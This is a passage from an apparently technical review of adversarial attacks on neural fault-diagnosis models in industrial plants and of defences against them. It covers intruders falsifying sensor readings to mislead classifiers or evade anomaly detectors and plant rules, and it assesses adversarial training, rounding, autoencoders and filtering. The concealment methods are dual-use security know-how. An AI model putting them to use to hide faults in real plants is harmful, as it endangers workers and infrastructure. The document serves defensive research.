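| Link from sensor to controller or edge device | Readings from the sensors on that link | An insider's access to the lowest level of the plant network |
| Controller, or its link to the SCADA system | Everything that controller reports | A foothold in the control network |
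| Historian or diagnosis server | All stored readings, and the diagnosis itself | Control of the server |
| Engineer's screen | What people see, but not what the network reads | Control of the display system |

Many controllers in the field are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption, as Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) note in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. Researchers therefore usually assume that an intruder on the local network can read sensor traffic and send false values.

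An attacker who controls the diagnosis server has little use for an adversarial example, because they can change the diagnosis directly. Adversarial examples are most useful to someone who cannot get into the server but can alter the readings sent to it. CISA recommends pushing data out of the control network in one direction and giving maintenance models read-only access. This stops a compromised model from harming the plant, but it does not stop an attacker from falsifying readings before they reach the model.

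### What the digital experiments take for granted

In the digital experiments, the attacker can change every reading and knows where each window starts and how the plant scales its data, and no other sensor or alarm contradicts the result.

An attacker could plausibly control every reading from a bearing with one accelerometer, since all 2,048 readings in a window come through one channel. This is much less plausible for a chemical plant. The 52 variables of the Tennessee Eastman process would normally pass through several controllers, and an intruder in one of them would reach only the variables it handles. Some of the variables are control actions, so the control system could compare a falsified valve position with the command it gave.

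Timing is a harder problem for the attacker. Chen and Yan computed a separate disturbance for each window, and the right change to the first reading can depend on the last reading. An attacker on a live link would have to collect the whole window, 0.17 seconds of data, before passing any of it on, or compute in advance a disturbance that works on windows they have not seen.

The attacker would also need to know where the server cuts the signal into windows. In the linear detector used earlier to explain FGSM, a shift that left only half the signs correct would cancel the attack's effect. Convolutional networks reuse their kernels along the window, so a shifted disturbance may keep some of its effect. But WDCNN's first-layer kernels move sixteen readings at a time, so only a shift by a multiple of sixteen would keep the disturbance lined up with them.

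Process data give an attacker more time, because a new reading arrives only every three minutes, but the windows overlap. If Pozdnyakov and colleagues' network ran at every new reading, each reading would appear in 32 successive windows. An attacker altering live data could set only the newest reading, and the readings that fooled one window would stay in the next ones. Altering a stored window all at once is easier. Erba and colleagues did show on a real test installation that an attacker can compute false readings within milliseconds at each time step, though their target was an anomaly detector, which flags unusual behaviour without naming a fault.

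In the Greek factory, the monitoring software records 100,000 vibration readings over four seconds of every minute and reduces them to four numbers, including the average strength and the highest peak. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues gave their networks these four numbers, along with the motor's speed, temperature and current, rather than the vibration waveform. A faint pattern computed for a network that reads waveforms would hardly change the four numbers, so an attacker would have to alter them after the software had computed them.

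The scaling is the easiest of these to find out. Lee and colleagues scaled each window by its own range, which anyone with the window can calculate. If a plant scales by the spread of its training data, an attacker could estimate that spread from recorded traffic. A modest error in the estimate would make the disturbance somewhat too large or small, but most of its signs would probably still be correct.

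Other sensors and alarms are a more serious obstacle. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) worked with two scaled-down research water plants in Singapore. One has 23 built-in rules. For example, if a tank's level reading falls to 500 millimetres or below, the inlet valve must be open 12 seconds later. Existing gradient attacks had limited success where such rules were active. They then added a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly recombining the best candidates, to choose the false valve and pump states. The combined attack passed the rules and lowered the accuracy of the neural anomaly detectors by more than 50% on average. The test assumed an insider who knew everything about the detector and could check whether false data would pass the rules.

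A disguised attack must also still have its intended effect on the plant. In *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, a 2019 study on one of the same test beds, the researchers could disguise a falsely high tank level so that the detector accepted it. For some other attacks, they found no input that both fooled the detector and kept the intended effect. They caution that they used only recorded data, so the real plant might respond differently.

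Staff can also check a bearing diagnosis in a way the attacker cannot interfere with. CISA advises training them to compare a model's output with other sensors and with their own senses. For example, a mechanic can take a reading directly from the motor with a hand-held meter, which bypasses the whole data route.

### Changing a single variable

Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, limited the attacker to changing one process variable. They had in mind an intruder who adds a small offset to one sensor, such as a thermometer. Their method tries the variables one at a time until changing one causes a misclassification. It uses only the classifier's output, so it also works on classifiers that have no gradient.

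The tests used 22 classes of the Tennessee Eastman data (21 faults and normal operation) and 1,941 records of surface defects in steel plates, each with 27 attributes. A deep neural network reached 75.8% accuracy on the Tennessee Eastman data and 78.4% on the steel plate data. Two older classifiers scored between 56% and 70%.

The size limit, which they call distortion, is a percentage of the variable's value after scaling to between 0 and 1. If a temperature ranges from 100 to 120 degrees, a 10% distortion allows a change of 1 degree at 110 degrees, where the scaled value is 0.5, but only 0.2 degrees at 102 degrees.

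On the Tennessee Eastman data, a distortion of 10% fooled the network on 36.5% of the samples it had classified correctly, and 20% fooled it on 62.6%. Accuracy over the whole test set would fall from 75.8% to about 48% at 10% distortion and about 28% at 20%. Zhuo and colleagues found the steel data harder to attack, and the two older classifiers somewhat more resistant than the network.

They also compared the method with FGSM and PGD at the same overall length of change (the square root of the summed squares). Changing one variable worked about as well on the Tennessee Eastman data and better on the steel data. If FGSM and PGD used their ordinary sign steps, the comparison is biased towards the one-variable attack, because those steps change every variable equally and so use much of the permitted length on variables that hardly affect the diagnosis.

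These success rates overstate what an intruder with one compromised sensor could do. The method can choose a different variable for each sample, but an intruder could alter only the sensor they had compromised, and the variables differed widely in how easily they changed the diagnosis. The method also needs the classifier's output for each trial. Erba and colleagues rule out such queries for industrial systems because every failed attempt could raise an alarm. Each input in this test was one set of simultaneous readings, whereas Pozdnyakov and colleagues used windows in which one sensor supplies 32 of 1,664 numbers and a single false reading changes only one.

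The success rates also count any wrong class as a success, so they do not measure how often a fault was classified as normal operation. The faults easiest to disguise were mostly ones the network already classified badly.

Zhuo and colleagues also tried to hide the changes from engineers, who often view process data as a plot that compresses all the variables into two or three dimensions. When the attack started with the variables that move a point least in this plot, the average shift fell from 0.1095 to 0.0068 for one common type of plot. However, this test had no limit on distortion, so a change invisible in the plot could still stand out on the altered sensor's trend line.

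To defend the network, the researchers retrained it on altered samples with the correct labels, changing only the half of the fault-variable combinations with the largest gradients. The retrained network resisted the one-variable attack better than the original. Its accuracy on unaltered Tennessee Eastman data was 0.63% higher than the original's and 2.27% higher than that of a network trained on ordinary FGSM examples. However, the FGSM-trained network was more resistant as the distortion grew. The published test covers only the one-variable attack, so it does not show how well the defence would work if an intruder altered several sensors together.

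### Loose bolts and a magnet

At the Greek factory, Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues made five changes to the fan motor during scheduled production stops and recorded how it then ran. They had already trained four networks to recognise normal operation and three faults. The best, a deep residual network, classified the recordings as follows.

| Change to the machine | Most frequent diagnosis | Share of predictions |
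|---|---|---|
| Sensor moved 5 mm and turned about 15° | Normal | 50.4% |
| One motor bolt loosened | Support cracking | 66.9% |
| New bearing fitted on a worn shaft | Normal | 68.7% |
| Bearing cap loosened | Bearing fault | 61.2% |
| Small magnet stuck to the impeller | Impeller unbalance | 89.3% |

They call these changes physical adversarial attacks, a term they define to include accidental interventions as well as deliberate ones. But nobody used the network to choose the position of the magnet or the angle of the sensor. The changes imitate common maintenance mistakes, so the experiment tests how a network performs under conditions missing from its training data. A network could pass that test and still fail on adversarial examples, which test it against the worst change someone can find within a limit, or the reverse.

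Some of the answers are not clearly wrong. A magnet on the impeller does unbalance it, and a motor with a shifted sensor is still healthy, so "normal" was the best available answer for about half of those predictions. The worn shaft is the worrying case because the network usually missed a real defect. The study introduces a summary score that averages the share of the most frequent diagnosis across the five disturbances. The score is about 67% here, but it does not distinguish a missed defect from a reasonable diagnosis.

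To defend the network, Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues kept its feature layers and trained a new classifier on top, using labelled recordings of the five disturbances and the real faults. With a random forest as the classifier, accuracy was 96.53%. They acknowledge that the data come from one motor and that such labels are costly to obtain. The classifier learned to recognise these five disturbances, and the study included no attacker who could adapt to it.

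The experiment shows that someone can change the diagnosis by loosening a bolt, without touching the plant's computers. Choosing which wrong diagnosis the network will give is much harder this way, because the attacker doesn't control the vibration that the loosened bolt adds.

### Tampering on record

Intruders have falsified plant data before. Stuxnet, the best-known case, slowed nuclear centrifuges and sent false sensor readings to the monitoring system so that nobody would notice.

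A campaign in 2026 also combined sabotage with concealment. The FBI and six other US agencies reported in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that intruders had reached controllers exposed to the internet in water, energy and government facilities. The intruders altered controller programs and the data on operators' screens. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without warning. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

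In August 2026, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned that intruders were using AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to read and write controller memory. The agencies judged that the intruders were gathering information and preparing for later disruption. They also judged that AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to make such tools, which weakens the argument that attacks on plants need rare expertise.

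None of these accounts mentions an adversarial example or an attack on a diagnosis model. Such an attack would be hard to recognise, since a bearing that failed after a falsified "healthy" reading would look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Still, the intruders on record succeeded with simpler methods.

### Would an intruder choose this method?

Sceptics can point to that record. Without a surrogate model or gradients, an attacker who can write to a controller can switch off its alarms, and one who can falsify readings can replay old data from a healthy machine.

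Erba and colleagues found, using data from water distribution systems, that replaying old values caused more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, because the old values no longer matched the live ones from the other sensors. Their own attacks adjusted the false readings to fit the rest. On one data set, altering 4 of 82 sensors cut the detector's recall, the share of attacks it caught, from 0.68 to 0.12. A black-box version, with no access to the detector, used a network trained on normal data to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones. These detectors looked for abnormal behaviour, so the result applies more to the alarms around a diagnosis network than to the network itself.

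An attacker has more reason to use adversarial examples in a chemical plant, where an intruder is likely to control only a few of many related sensors, than on a bearing monitored by one accelerometer. An attacker who can alter every reading from that accelerometer can just as easily send a recording of the healthy machine. The recording would also pass an engineer's check of its frequency spectrum, whereas a small disturbance leaves much of the fault's signature in the signal.

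Replaying recorded vibration from a bearing could still fail when the motor changes speed or stops, because the recording would not change with it. A live signal with a small disturbance added would follow those changes, so this attack might hide a slowly growing fault for longer. The disturbance would have to keep working for weeks as loads changed and the defect worsened, but the bearing experiments measured success one window of signal at a time.

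## How much does adversarial training protect, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In the benchmark on the Tennessee Eastman data, it kept the TCN's accuracy between 72% and 76% under every attack at the largest budget, compared with 19% to 42% without it. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered data by 13 percentage points. Bearing researchers use the method too, but mostly to cope with random noise, and few have attacked the networks they trained.

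### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has done as much harm as the budget allows. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, write this as a min-max problem:

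min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the worst disturbance δ for one window, and in the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts θ to reduce the loss under that disturbance. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with FGSM or PGD. If the approximation is poor, the network learns to resist only a weak attacker.

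In practice, most trainers also keep the unaltered data in the loss, so that the network does not neglect normal operation. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used

loss = L(x, y) + λ · L(x′, y)

where x′ is the attacked version of the window and λ sets how much the attacked data count. They trained on equal amounts of normal and attacked data.

Each training step takes a small batch of windows and uses FGSM or PGD to build an attacked copy of each one. The copy keeps the true label, so an attacked window from a bearing with an inner-race fault is still labelled as an inner-race fault. The step then runs both versions through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the two losses. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed and the old attacks may no longer work.

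Generating an adversarial example takes one extra forward and backward pass through the network with FGSM and ten with ten-step PGD. Zhao and colleagues found that training an image classifier took 103 minutes with ten-step PGD and 21 minutes with a single-step method. Once trained, the network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

Some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable. If a faulty window differs from a healthy one by less than 2ε in every reading, an attacker can move both to the midpoint between them, and no classifier can give that single input two different labels. In the earlier example, where temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker hide any difference of up to 3 degrees. If the temperature normally varies by only 0.1 degrees, an ordinary network could easily detect a shift of 2 degrees. A network that has to resist the attack cannot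 rely on that shift and must detect the fault from a variable that changes by more than the attacker can hide.

### Results on the chemical plant

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tried four kinds of adversarial training on their TCN, combining FGSM or PGD with either a fixed budget of 0.1 or a budget drawn at random for each window from values between 0.015 and 0.3.

| Training examples | Accuracy on unaltered data |
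|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 90% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 90% |
| FGSM, varied ε | 78% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 78% |
| PGD, varied ε | 77% |

Training on FGSM examples at ε = 0.1 did not reduce accuracy on clean data, but it also did not protect the network against attacks at ε = 0.05 or ε = 0.2. The failure at 0.05 is more revealing because every change allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.1, so a network that resisted all attacks at 0.1 would have resisted the smaller ones too. This network had probably learned to resist only FGSM steps of about the size it saw in training.

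PGD with varied budgets gave the best protection across all six attacks, and Pozdnyakov and colleagues chose it for their final comparison.

| Attack on the TCN | Undefended, ε = 0.3 | Trained, ε = 0.06 | Trained, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 42% | 77% | 76% |
| FGSM | 31% | 76% | 74% |
| FGSM on a surrogate | 33% | 76% | 74% |
| PGD | 29% | 76% | 73% |
| DeepFool | 31% | 76% | 73% |
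| Carlini–Wagner | 19% | 76% | 72% |

The results for the other two networks were almost identical. At the largest budget, the lowest accuracy under any attack was 72% for the recurrent network and 71% for the fully connected one. Both scored 76 or 77% at the smallest budget, so adversarial training probably lowered their clean accuracy about as much as it lowered the TCN's.

The order of the attacks in the table suggests that the protection is real. The surrogate attack, which does not need the defended model's gradients, did slightly less damage than the white-box attacks PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. If training had only made those gradients useless to an attacker, the surrogate attack should have done more.

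The 72% is only an upper limit on the network's accuracy under the worst possible attack. The benchmark's PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks may be weaker than the originals, for the reasons given earlier. Pozdnyakov and colleagues also did not test budgets above 0.3, the largest used in training, so their results do not show how the network performs against larger ones.

They also don't break down the 13 lost points by fault. In the earlier illustration, each fault accounts for 2.5% of the windows, so 13 points could mean slightly worse results everywhere or a complete failure to recognise about five of the 28 faults. The model is most likely to stop recognising faults with small effects on the sensors, for the reason given above. A plant engineer could accept the first outcome more easily, but would need the accuracy for each fault to know which had occurred.

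### Why training on single-step attacks can fail

Single-step training takes about a fifth of the time, but it can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting. The network loses nearly all its accuracy under multi-step attacks, often within one pass through the training data, while still resisting FGSM. The research on this failure comes from image classifiers.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded such a collapse. In one pass through the data, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%, so someone watching only the latter would have thought training was going well.

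A network can resist FGSM and fail under PGD because FGSM uses a single gradient. The weights can change so that this gradient points in a harmless direction. FGSM then produces inputs that the network classifies easily, and training never includes the harmful inputs elsewhere within the budget. Pan measured how closely the training attack's direction matched PGD's, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The agreement fell from 0.82 to 0.00 between the same two saves.

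Pan argues that training does not repair the damage because the training loss barely changes as robustness collapses, so almost nothing pushes the weights back. Pan moved the weights step by step from a robust version of the network to a collapsed one. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level throughout, but the network lost between 69% and 77% of its accuracy under PGD.

Researchers explain the collapse known as catastrophic overfitting in different ways. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a trigger pattern. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed network has lost nearly all the features that several classes share. It also distinguishes this sudden collapse from robust overfitting,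 in which accuracy under attack declines gradually. These accounts could describe the same event.

*SORA* (2026), a paper on adversarial training with less computation, lists remedies that include adding random noise before the gradient step, adapting step sizes during training, and adding penalty terms to the loss. Zhao and colleagues found that the noise and the gradient step partly cancel, so with a limit of 8/255 the average change was only 6/255. Their own method takes a longer step when the two point in opposing directions. It reached 48.53% accuracy under ten-step PGD after 22 minutes of training, against 49.12% for full PGD training, which took 103 minutes.

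But a small increase in the standard step, from 10/255 to 12/255, cut accuracy under PGD to 0.01%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 81.78% to 82.35%.

Pan tries to prevent the collapse by keeping a running average of the weights and restoring it whenever accuracy under PGD drops. This worked in every run with a modified training method but failed with plain FGSM training.

The TCN trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.1 shows the same symptoms, since it kept its clean accuracy but gained no general protection. Catastrophic overfitting is a likely but not established explanation, because Pozdnyakov and colleagues did not track the network's accuracy under PGD during training. When the budget varied, FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by 12 points, about as much as PGD training did. Varying the step length may have kept the network from adapting to one step size.

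An engineer who uses single-step training can guard against the problem by running a PGD attack on validation data after each pass through the training set. The attack needs enough steps, because Pan's collapsed network still reached 86% accuracy under three-step PGD.

### How common must attacks be for training to pay?

Adversarial training makes the TCN perform worse when it is not under attack. The calculation below, which Pozdnyakov and colleagues did not make, uses the benchmark's figures to estimate how common attacks must be for the protection to be worth this loss.

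Suppose an attacker alters a share *p* of all windows with PGD at ε = 0.06. The undefended TCN is right on 90% of normal windows and 42% of attacked ones, and the trained TCN on 77% and 76%. Their overall accuracies are

undefended: 0.90 · (1 − p) + 0.42 · p = 0.90 − 0.48p

trained: 0.77 · (1 − p) + 0.76 · p = 0.77 − 0.01p

Adversarial training gives higher overall accuracy only if the attacker alters more than p = 0.13 / 0.47, or about 28%, of the windows. In a plant that never stops, that is equivalent to altering every window for about 100 days a year. If 1% of windows are attacked, the adversarially trained network is right about 77% of the time and the undefended one 89.5%.

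Under the most damaging attack on each network, the threshold is 37% at a perturbation budget of ε = 0.015 and 20% at ε = 0.3.

Overall accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, which they are not in a plant. In general, if training adds a cost *a* to each normal window and saves a cost *b* on each attacked one, it pays when

p > a / (a + b)

If all errors count equally, *a* is 0.13 (the fall from 0.90 to 0.77) and *b* is 0.34 (the gap between 0.76 and 0.42). If a missed fault counts *R* times as much as a false alarm, the result depends on which errors training adds and which it prevents. The benchmark does not report this, so the table gives the two extreme cases.

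| Cost of a missed fault, in false alarms | Training adds false alarms and prevents missed faults | Training adds missed faults and prevents false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 79% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 97% |

If a missed fault is as bad as 100 false alarms, adversarial training could be worthwhile when one window in 250 is under attack, or only when nearly all of them are.

Even in the favourable case, the model raises false alarms on an extra 13% of all windows. If 30% of windows are healthy, as in the earlier illustration, that means an alarm on an additional 43% of healthy windows, and operators would soon ignore the system. Real plants are healthy much more of the time than the simulated ones, so false alarms would account for more of the everyday harm.

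The calculation also assumes that attacks fall on windows at random. A saboteur hiding one fault would alter every window while that fault is present, perhaps for a few days a year, so the share of attacked windows over the year would be tiny. For this attacker, the plant should compare the damage from the hidden fault with the cost of a year of extra wrong diagnoses.

### Bearings: mostly a remedy for noise

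Many bearing researchers use adversarial training to protect networks against noise rather than attacks. Random noise is seldom the most harmful disturbance, so a network that copes with gradient-based attacks should also cope with noise. The Tennessee Eastman results support this. Under random noise at ε = 0.3, adversarial training raised the TCN's accuracy from 42% to 76%.

Peng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training of multi-scale channel attention network for enhanced robustness*, combined adversarial training with a network that uses kernels of several widths and learns how much weight to give each. They reported 99.44% accuracy on the CWRU bearing data at −3 decibels, where the noise has twice the power of the signal. On the Paderborn data at 0 decibels, adversarial training improved the accuracy of several networks by an average of 36.42%.

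Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Federated Learning for Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, added FGSM examples to federated learning, in which several companies train one model without sharing their recordings. In their main set-up, they replaced 40% of each company's training samples with attacked versions. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered accuracy on unaltered CWRU data from 99.27% to 98.87% but improved accuracy under random noise. The noise was mild, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 14 decibels at its strongest, if their scaling gives the signals a standard deviation of 1.

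Without a test under a multi-step attack, a loss of only 0.4 points of clean accuracy, compared with 13 on the chemical plant, could mean either that the training protects the model with little loss or that it doesn't protect it at all. The TCN also lost no clean accuracy when single-step training failed to protect it, and image classifiers even gain clean accuracy when their robustness collapses.

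*Bearing Anomaly Detection Method Based on Multimodal Fusion and Self-Adversarial Learning* (2026) uses recordings from trains in service, which are harder than laboratory data. Its network has one branch for the vibration signal and another for an image made from that signal, and combines their features. Adversarial training perturbs these combined features, not the sensor readings, with a single FGSM-style step. The network's F1 score stayed above 83% at −4 decibels, while two simpler convolutional networks lost more than 12%.

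That comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the simpler networks also lacked the second branch. The test set had only about 45 abnormal samples. The results also give little evidence that the training protects against an intruder who alters the readings, because a small change in the readings can become a large change in the features.

*Cyber-Resilient Fault Diagnosis Methodology in Inverter-Based Resource-Dominated Microgrids with Single-Point Measurement* (2025) tests against cruder tampering in power inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current. Its network trains on PGD examples at ε = 0.1 that grow harder over time, and revisits earlier attacks to prevent forgetting. The data set includes four kinds of tampering: a constant offset of 10%, random noise, stale values in place of 20% of the measurements, and replayed signals. An intruder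 could carry these out without a copy of the model, and a network that handles them may still fail against an attack computed for it.

Only one of these bearing studies, *SCS-JPGD* by Wang, Cheng and Du (2025), measured accuracy under an adversarial attack. They trained a small convolutional network to tell healthy bearings from three fault types in the CWRU data, separately for each of the four motor speeds. They scaled the readings to between 0 and 1 and set ε to 0.009.

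| Motor speed (revolutions per minute) | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: attacked | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,730 | 79.34% | 4.43% | 90.34% | 66.72% |
| 1,750 | 70.07% | 8.06% | 93.42% | 60.36% |
| 1,772 | 77.47% | 39.80% | 94.24% | 74.01% |
| 1,797 | 91.39% | 1.84% | 99.80% | 69.47% |

Adversarial training raised attacked accuracy to between 60% and 74%, averaging 68%. The abstract gives an average of 84.6%, which these figures do not support. Adversarial training also raised clean accuracy by 8 to 23 points, whereas it lowered clean accuracy on the chemical plant data. Ordinary networks usually exceed 99% on CWRU recordings, so the ones in this comparison were probably poorly trained, and the table cannot show how the defence would affect a good network's clean accuracy.

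The attack budget was also small. If the vibration has a root-mean-square value of 0.1 on this scale, as assumed earlier for Chen and Yan's data, ε = 0.009 puts the perturbation about 21 decibels below the signal. Wang and colleagues also tried ε = 0.05, about 6 decibels below the signal, roughly the strength of the transfer attacks that Lee and colleagues ran on bearing networks. Adversarial training failed at this larger budget. Accuracy under attack was 8% and 14% in the two runs with a step size of 0.001, and zero in the two runs with a step size of 0.005. If the attack took 20 steps, as in the main experiment, the smaller steps could move a reading by at most 0.02, so only the larger ones could use the whole budget.

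In three of those four runs, clean accuracy was still above 95%. High clean accuracy with almost no resistance to PGD is typical of catastrophic overfitting. The printed training procedure is consistent with this because it uses a single step of size ε, although the list of settings gives 20 steps. A budget too large for these signals could produce the same pattern. Training the same network on multi-step examples at ε = 0.05 and testing it with a full-strength PGD attack would help distinguish these explanations.

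## Does processing the input before diagnosis protect the network?

Some defences round the readings, filter them, or rebuild the whole window before the network classifies it, whereas adversarial training changes the network's weights. On the Tennessee Eastman data, rounding and rebuilding both helped the TCN against small attacks, but in the settings tested most fully they lowered clean accuracy by 8 and 13 points. The protection depends heavily on whether the attacker takes the processing step into account, which few industrial tests allow. Randomised smoothing has a mathematical guarantee, but only for changes much smaller than those the bearing attacks make.

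### Rounding the readings

Quantisation rounds each reading to the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid. Pozdnyakov and colleagues retrained the TCN on data rounded to grids of different sizes.

| Values on the grid | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rounding | 90% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 16 | 81% |
| 32 | 82% |
| 64 | 86% |
| 128 | 87% |
| 256 | 90% |

Pozdnyakov and colleagues rounded each input value to one of 32 levels as a compromise, because fewer levels would erase small differences between faults and more would leave most of the attack in place.

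They do not state what range the grid covers. If its 32 values span −4 to 4 standard deviations, neighbouring values are about 0.25 apart, and a reading of 0.30 rounds to 0.25. If an attacker adds 0.06, the reading becomes 0.36, which still rounds to 0.25 because the switch to 0.50 comes at 0.375, so rounding removes the change. A reading of 0.35 also rounds to 0.25, but the same attack raises it to 0.41, which rounds to 0.50. The network then receives a change of 0.25, about four times what the attacker added.

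These two effects can cancel out. If the readings are spread evenly between grid values, 24% of them (0.06 / 0.25) cross a switching point, and each of those moves by 0.25. The average change is 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06, the same as the attacker's original change. Rounding would therefore not protect the linear detector used earlier to explain FGSM, which adds up 2,048 weighted readings. Rounding can help when readings bunch together, as those of a steady temperature do. If the temperature is midway between two switching points, rounding removes a small change from every reading, but if it is next to one, a small change can move nearly all of them to a different grid value.

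With 256 values over the same range, the steps are only 0.03 apart, so a change of 0.06 moves every reading by one or two steps. This fits the finding that the finer grid did not reduce clean accuracy but left the TCN more vulnerable.

The next table gives the TCN's attacked accuracy without rounding and with 32 values.

| Budget | FGSM: none | FGSM: rounded | PGD: none | PGD: rounded | Surrogate: none | Surrogate: rounded |
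|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.015 | 57% | 81% | 55% | 82% | 62% | 80% |
| ε = 0.03 | 49% | 77% | 47% | 80% | 52% | 70% |
| ε = 0.06 | 44% | 59% | 42% | 69% | 46% | 54% |
| ε = 0.3 | 31% | 29% | 29% | 30% | 33% | 37% |

Rounding helped a great deal at the two smallest budgets and hardly at all at the largest. At ε = 0.06, PGD did less damage to the rounded TCN than FGSM did, although PGD is normally the stronger attack, and FGSM on a surrogate did the most damage. The likely reason is gradient masking. Rounding is flat except at its jumps, so a gradient computed through it is zero and gives the attacker no direction. The standard way round this is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker applies rounding as usual in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. The simplest stand-in treats the readings as unchanged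 by rounding. Pozdnyakov and colleagues do not say how they handled the rounding in their attacks.

They also combined rounding with adversarial training on FGSM examples at ε = 0.1, expecting rounding to weaken the training attacks and make them easier to learn from. With 256 grid values, clean accuracy was 89%. The combination resisted most of their attacks but not PGD, which cut accuracy to 68% at ε = 0.06 and 42% at ε = 0.3. Rounding this fine removes almost none of an ε = 0.1 perturbation, so their reasoning probably doesn't explain why the combination helped.

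### Rebuilding the window with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that encodes its input, usually in compressed form, and then rebuilds the input from that encoding. Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained a simple one to recover the original windows from copies with added noise. It should therefore learn the regular patterns in plant data and drop whatever doesn't fit them, including an attacker's changes.

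The autoencoder also removes some of the information needed for diagnosis. With it, the TCN's clean accuracy fell from 90% to 75% when the network was trained on the original data, and to 77% when it was trained on the autoencoder's output. Clean accuracy was also 77% after adversarial training with PGD.

In return, the retrained TCN kept at least 73% accuracy under every attack at ε = 0.06. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 66% under PGD, 60% under FGSM and 53% under FGSM computed on a surrogate model, while the adversarially trained TCN scored 73% or 74% under the same three attacks.

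An autoencoder is differentiable, so a white-box attacker can treat it and the diagnosis network as one longer network and compute gradients through both. The attacker would look for changes to the input that survive the autoencoder's reconstruction, for instance because they resemble the pattern of another fault. Pozdnyakov and colleagues do not say whether their white-box attacks computed gradients through the autoencoder. The surrogate attack did more damage than any of the white-box attacks at ε = 0.3, which suggests that the white-box attacks failed to find some changes that cause misdiagnosis. Pozdnyakov and colleagues see potential in better autoencoder designs, but say that the autoencoder's own vulnerability still needs study.

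### Normalising the readings

Chen and Yan proposed adding a normalisation layer before the first convolution. The layer subtracts the mean of a batch of data, divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by one learned number and adds another. They had noticed that AlexNet, the only network on which targeted PGD nearly always succeeded, lacked such a layer, while the networks that resisted had one.

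They added the normalisation layer to AlexNet, and their chart shows that FGSM and PGD attacks then succeeded less often. When they removed normalisation from the other networks, the attacks succeeded more often, by varying amounts.

But the layer cannot remove an attacker's change. Suppose a window varies by about 0.1 around a mean of 0.5, and the attacker changes each reading by 0.05. After the layer subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.1, the signal varies by about 1 and the attacker's change is 0.5. The change is half the signal's variation both before and after. Chen and Yan argue that the layer amplifies small differences between classes, but it amplifies the attack by the same factor. Any gain in robustness must come from the different weights the network learns when it trains with the layer.

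FGSM and PGD are also a weak test of this defence. The normalisation layer is differentiable, so it does not block an attacker's gradient. But if it made AlexNet more confident, the cross-entropy gradient could become too small to use, and both attacks could fail even though the network could still be fooled. DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner or a surrogate attack would have checked this. Normalisation did not protect the other networks from untargeted PGD.

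### Filters and purifiers

A low-pass filter smooths a signal by removing fast changes. In *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness*, Ziyadinov and Tereshonok (2023) trained a classifier on a mixture of sharp and blurred images, then blurred images before classifying them. FGSM changes of 4 to 5% of the brightness range reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, and blurring recovered part of the loss. They added the FGSM changes before blurring, so the attack did not account for the filter.

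An attacker who knows about the filter can get past it. If the filter replaces each reading with the average of itself and its two neighbours, a disturbance that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 shrinks to a third of its size, but one that stays at +0.1 for ten readings and then at −0.1 for ten passes almost unchanged. Ziyadinov and Tereshonok acknowledge that their method will not work well against low-frequency attacks. The filter is also a convolution with fixed weights, so the attacker can compute the gradient through it as through any other layer. A strong filter may remove useful information too. For example, one that blocked everything above 4 kilohertz would erase both spectral peaks that marked the healthy CWRU bearings.

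Adversarial purification replaces the fixed filter with a generative model, now usually a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to clean data in increasing amounts. To purify an input, it removes noise step by step, which should also remove the attacker's changes and leave data that resembles the training set.

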